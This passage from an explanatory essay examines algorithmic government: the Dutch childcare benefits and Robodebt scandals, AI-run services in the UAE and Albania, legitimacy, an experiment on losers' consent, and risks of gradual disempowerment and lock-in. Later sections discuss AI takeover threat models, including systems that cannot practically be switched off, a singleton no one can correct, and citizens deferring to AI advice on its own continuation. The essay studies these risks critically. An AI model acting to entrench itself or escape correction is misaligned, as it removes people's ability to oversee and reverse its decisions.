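Appeals failed partly because the tax authority explained its decisions badly, was slow to handle objections, and did not have them reviewed independently of the official who made the first decision. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, also accepted the all-or-nothing approach, and the tax authority took the court's rulings as proof that it had no other option. The court changed its position only in October 2019. It apologised to parents in 2021, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

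The Ombudsman exposed the treatment of 232 families in August 2017. Within a month, the responsible minister told parliament there was no evidence of unnecessary suffering. An internal memo in March 2017 had admitted errors and argued for compensation, but nobody had shown it to the minister. Ministers treated the case as isolated until 2019. The tax authority also misled the data protection authority several times and at first denied having a register of people with dual nationality, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

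It is still unclear how many people the scandal harmed. According to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), a government statement from March, 69,000 people applied for redress and the state recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. But an investigation by the newspaper NRC, described in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), found that at least 20,000 of the parents who received compensation were not victims. If so, the true number could be close to half the official one.

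Redress has been slow as well. In March 2026 about 9,000 parents were waiting for a commission to assess their individual losses. Clearing the queue would have taken another 15 years, so the government asked the parents to choose a faster route. IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* reports that more than 4,000 people are also waiting for help from their local councils, and that a new test for discrimination in public bodies will remain voluntary.

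### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, gave software a larger role but used a much simpler calculation. Welfare payments depended on a person's income each fortnight, but tax records gave yearly income. The software divided the yearly figure evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaged over the year, their income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so they seem to have hidden income throughout their claim. The government asked people to disprove such figures, sometimes with payslips that were years old, and often demanded repayment if they couldn't.

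In 2023, an official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way would be unlawful unless the law changed. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, write that the supposed debts totalled A$1.7 billion and involved 433,000 people. They also cite testimony from mothers whose sons killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

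Some Australians did win their appeals. Tribunal members ruled that an average did not prove a debt, but these rulings were not public and applied only to the person who had appealed. The government could have challenged them at a higher level, where a defeat would have been public, but it did not, and it kept using the method. The scheme collapsed in November 2019, after the government conceded in a court case that a debt based on averaging was not lawful.

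The two scandals combined different kinds of fault:

| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | Used citizenship to select people for checks | Assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight |
| **Law** | Had no hardship clause | Did not permit debts based on averages alone |
| **Management** | Reclaimed a year's money for small errors | Went ahead despite legal advice |
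| **Appeals** | Courts supported the strict approach for years | Successful appeals did not stop the scheme |

More accurate software would not have fixed most of this. A model that found every missing signature and did not discriminate would have sent even more Dutch families into the all-or-nothing system. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh say that a self-learning system wrongly accused families, but this account gives too little weight to the officials, ministers and judges involved.

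They are more convincing about scale and the burden of proof. An error in software can harm thousands of families before anyone notices, while a caseworker who makes the same error in one file harms only one. Both governments also required people to prove their innocence, which was hardest for those with little time, money or legal help.

A second Dutch inquiry, described in the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that the underlying problems remained and that a similar scandal could happen "tomorrow". It recommended better legal aid and a right to personal contact with the government. Personal contact would help only if the official had the power to change the decision.

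### Governments that want AI to decide

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of its government services within two years. According to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, the government describes AI as an "executive partner" that will analyse, decide and act without human intervention. They also report that the government will judge ministries partly by how quickly they adopt AI. The government says people come first, but Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless. They imagine a mother whose benefits stop and whose appeal passes from one automated system to another.

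The deadline is April 2028, so it is too early to judge the results. The potential harm depends largely on which services the plan covers, and a target of half of all services does not distinguish between low-risk and high-risk ones. An agent that renews a driving licence can do little harm if a person can easily correct its mistakes, but one that cancels a residency permit could cause someone to lose their job and home.

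In September 2025 Albania went further in name, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister that would make public procurement free of corruption. Diella had previously helped people use the government's website. Rama said that decisions on public contracts would move from ministries to Diella step by step. The presidential decree behind the appointment made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so a human politician is still accountable for it.

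This arrangement keeps someone accountable, but it weakens the claim that software can take politics out of procurement. Software can't take a bribe, but a corrupt official could still write the selection criteria to suit a particular company. Publishing the criteria, the bids and the reasons for each decision would make this easier to detect, whether or not AI was involved.

AI has a better record when it helps officials without deciding anything. In 2025 the UK government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool and officials each sorted the responses by theme, and the government reported nearly identical results. The government was assessing its own tool, but officials could catch mistakes fairly easily by comparing each response with its label. The sorting also didn't determine what the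 rules should be.

Leaving decisions to people doesn't guarantee accountability either. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls seeing "four blokes from the same school" create British policy overnight with pizza and beer. Gilbert also describes a £3.7 billion reform of probation in 2014, which paid companies according to whether offenders reoffended. The data took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. The number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. Gilbert adds that policymakers sometimes choose distant or diluted goals so that nobody can blame them for the result, which long-term policies make particularly easy.

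### Good outcomes and legitimacy

Suppose one country's parliament debates the pension age and votes to raise it to 68, while in another country an AI system that nobody authorised imposes the same age. The effects on workers may be identical, but opponents in the first country had a vote, heard the arguments, and can try to elect a government that will reverse the decision. That gives them a reason to accept it that opponents in the second country lack. Legitimacy gives people good reason to accept a decision, even one they opposed, and it does not depend on whether the decision turns out well.

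The philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that algorithms put legitimacy at risk. "Algocracy" means government by algorithm. Danaher adapts an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that doesn't depend on how people made them.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
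3. If so, it seems that those people should have more authority.

Estlund resists the last step, because people can reasonably object to being ruled by experts whose superiority they don't accept. Danaher raises a similar problem with algorithms. If an algorithm consistently makes better decisions, there will be pressure to defer to it, but citizens may be unable to follow its reasoning or take any real part in the process. Danaher considers two responses. Society could keep algorithms out of public decisions, but it would lose their benefits. Or it could accommodate them, for example by having people review their decisions, but reviewers may not understand a system well enough to disagree with it. Danaher doubts that either response will work without giving up other things people value.

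One reply is that citizens already accept many decisions they can't follow. Few voters could check the model that a central bank uses to set interest rates, but they can read the bank's explanations, hear other economists criticise it and elect the politicians who set its goal. On this view, an AI system could be legitimate if people authorised it, could challenge its decisions and could remove it, even if they didn't understand every calculation.

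This reply shows that opacity alone doesn't make a decision illegitimate. But it depends on critics who understand the subject about as well as the decision-maker. If AI systems became far better than every human economist, the critics might have to be AI systems too, and the public would have to decide which of them to trust. The reply also doesn't justify systems that people can't challenge in practice. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe an algorithm in Arkansas that replaced nurses in deciding how much home care disabled people received. Even its creators couldn't fully explain how it worked, and a court eventually stopped its use.

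### Can AI help losers to accept a decision?

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a result "losers' consent". In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could increase it. They recruited 181 Americans online to vote on three proposals, including a $30-an-hour minimum wage, and told all of them that every decision had gone against them.

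The experiment varied whether participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and views, and whether they saw an interactive display of other people. The display placed these people along a line according to how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Viewers could click on a person to read about their life and hear recordings from their interview. One of the four groups had both the interview and the display, one had neither, and the other two had one each.

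Among people who had not been interviewed, the display increased trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it was reached by 0.77. It also seemed to make people more willing to abide by the decision, but this effect was smaller (0.34) and the evidence weaker (p = 0.06). The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations among those who didn't see the display, but had no clear effect on most other measures.

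The display didn't make people significantly more curious about others or more willing to engage with them, and it didn't measurably change their views on the policies. It also raised trust much less among people who had been interviewed, by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted more negatively to losing. This is a problem for any government that hopes to win consent by asking people for more of their time.

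The participants also had little at stake, since none of the decisions would take effect. A worker who had to wait another year for a pension might be less forgiving. In interviews afterwards, several participants said a majority alone was not a good enough reason, and they wanted to know why a proposal had passed or failed. They generally preferred that AI collect and summarise opinions and that people make the final decision.

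To make everyone lose in the experiment, Fulay and colleagues chose which people to display so that average support matched the result they had fixed in advance. This created a false majority from genuine recordings. One participant who suspected that the percentages were false found it convincing to hear their own voice among the recordings. A government could use the same method to win trust for a decision it had already made. People's trust in a process is therefore poor evidence of its legitimacy unless someone independent can check the count.

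### Who sets the goal, and who can switch it off?

People can have formal authority over a system without really controlling it. In the Dutch case, ministers were responsible for benefits policy, but a budget target shaped what officials did. The tax authority received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that amount every year by reducing incorrect payments. The minister at the time later testified to having known about this plan, but not about how the tax authority would carry it out. An AI system with the same target would have had the same incentive to look for mistakes, and might have found many more.

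The power to switch a system off can also exist in law but be unusable in practice. A parliament may have the legal right to shut down an AI system that pays pensions, but if the ministry has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, a shutdown would leave millions of people unpaid. That dependence would be enough to protect the system, even if it did nothing to resist.

The company that supplies the AI may also be able to shut it off. Carvalho (2025) warns in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that AI companies could gain the power to cause the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country access to essential systems. A government could reduce this risk by running models on its own computers or keeping a second supplier, but both would cost money.

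In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. This singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. It could make governments keep to a mackerel quota or stop an arms race, which no outside body can readily do today. But no outside body could make the singleton keep its own promises. If it had bad goals or made a serious mistake, no rival could correct it and people would have nowhere to escape to. A singleton could be good or bad, but either way it would be hard to combine perfect enforcement with a way out.

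### When governments no longer need people

Human influence could also fade without a singleton. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems could do all this work more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to respond to people, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

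Suppose a government collects £100 billion a year, of which £80 billion depends on people's work. If half of all workers went on strike for a year, the government would lose £40 billion, so it has to take their demands seriously. Now suppose that AI companies provide £90 billion and people's work only £10 billion. The same strike would cost the government £5 billion. People could still vote, but they would have lost much of their ability to make the government respect their votes.

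Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area can speed up losses in another. Companies that earn their money from AI could spend some of it lobbying for favourable laws, while AI-made media shaped voters' views of those laws. People normally use political power to correct problems in the economy and economic power to resist bad governments. If they lost both at once, they might be unable to recover either.

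Carvalho makes a similar argument from history. Industrialisation caused upheaval and the threat of revolution, and governments responded with pensions, public schools and unemployment insurance. If elites no longer needed a healthy, educated population, they would have an incentive to undo these reforms and little reason to support a basic income for people without work. Carvalho thinks this is unlikely but would be catastrophic, and recommends stronger competition policy and changes to political institutions.

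Brynjolfsson and Hitzig raise a related worry, based on a model in which local managers lose bargaining power when headquarters can own their knowledge. They describe three ways this could affect politics. Large companies have more money for lobbying. Companies whose AI systems select and summarise the news can influence what the public discusses. And if learning a skill no longer pays, people may invest less in education, which is associated with political participation and stable democracy. They treat the last as an open question, and say the danger depends more on whether those with power are accountable than on centralisation itself.

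### Could AI strengthen citizens instead?

Others expect AI to give ordinary people more influence. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook of 34 chapters on the subject. Several proposals would help citizens take part in politics. AI could put official documents into plain language, turn someone's everyday experience into a clear argument, or keep a record of objections that a council had not answered. Pournaras and colleagues argue that technology doesn't serve the will of the people by default but that designers can build it to do so. They also warn against optimising a society for a single goal, which would ignore things that are hard to measure, such as friendship and trust.

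These tools would help people express their views, but the disempowerment argument is about whether anyone would have to act on them. An excellent AI lawyer makes a tenant stronger only if the landlord has to obey the court. Both sides could therefore be right, because AI could improve public debate for some years while weakening the economic power people need to get their views acted on.

A better reply is that rights don't depend only on being useful. Retired people and many disabled people do no paid work, yet democracies spend a lot on them. Norway stayed a democracy after oil made its government rich, and it saves much of the money in a public fund. Laws and habits can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its government still needs people to run the country. Retired people also have working relatives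 who vote and expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows how well these protections would hold if almost everyone were economically unnecessary.

Governments could prepare by giving people a source of power that doesn't depend on their work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention public wealth funds, rights over personal data and citizens' assemblies, without endorsing any of them. They also note that competition law can limit the size of companies. These measures would be easier to pass while workers can still strike and politicians still need their support.

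### How lock-in could happen by accident

Lock-in is a situation that becomes very hard to reverse. A dictator might create it deliberately, but it could also result from many sensible decisions. Suppose ten government agencies use AI for most of their work, and each keeps a team that can do that work by hand. If one agency's system fails, the others can lend it staff. Closing a team saves its agency £5 million a year but leaves fewer people to lend, which raises the expected cost of failures by £1 million a year for each of the ten agencies.

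Each agency gains £4 million by closing its team, whatever the others do. But if all ten close, each saves £5 million and loses £10 million, so all of them are worse off. This is the same problem as the fishing fleets', except that the shared resource is trained staff rather than fish. It is also harder to undo, because the people who knew how to do the work will have retired or forgotten how, and there may be nobody left to train new ones.

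Competition between countries could have the same effect. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh expect other governments to feel pressure to copy the UAE. If one country could act in minutes by letting AI make military or economic decisions, a rival might feel unsafe waiting for human approval. Even if both countries would prefer that they both wait, each might be afraid to be the only one that does.

People might also stop wanting to reverse course. A generation that had always asked an AI system for political advice might ask it whether to keep using it. The answer could be honest and still reflect the assumptions of the people who built the system decades earlier. Citizens would have few other sources to check the answer against and no experience of governing without the system.

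The government could prevent the first kind of lock-in by requiring every agency to keep its team, and by switching the AI off for a day each year to check that the team could cope. In the example, this would leave each agency £5 million a year better off than if all the teams closed. But the savings from closing a team would appear in the next budget, while the benefit of keeping it might not be visible for twenty years.
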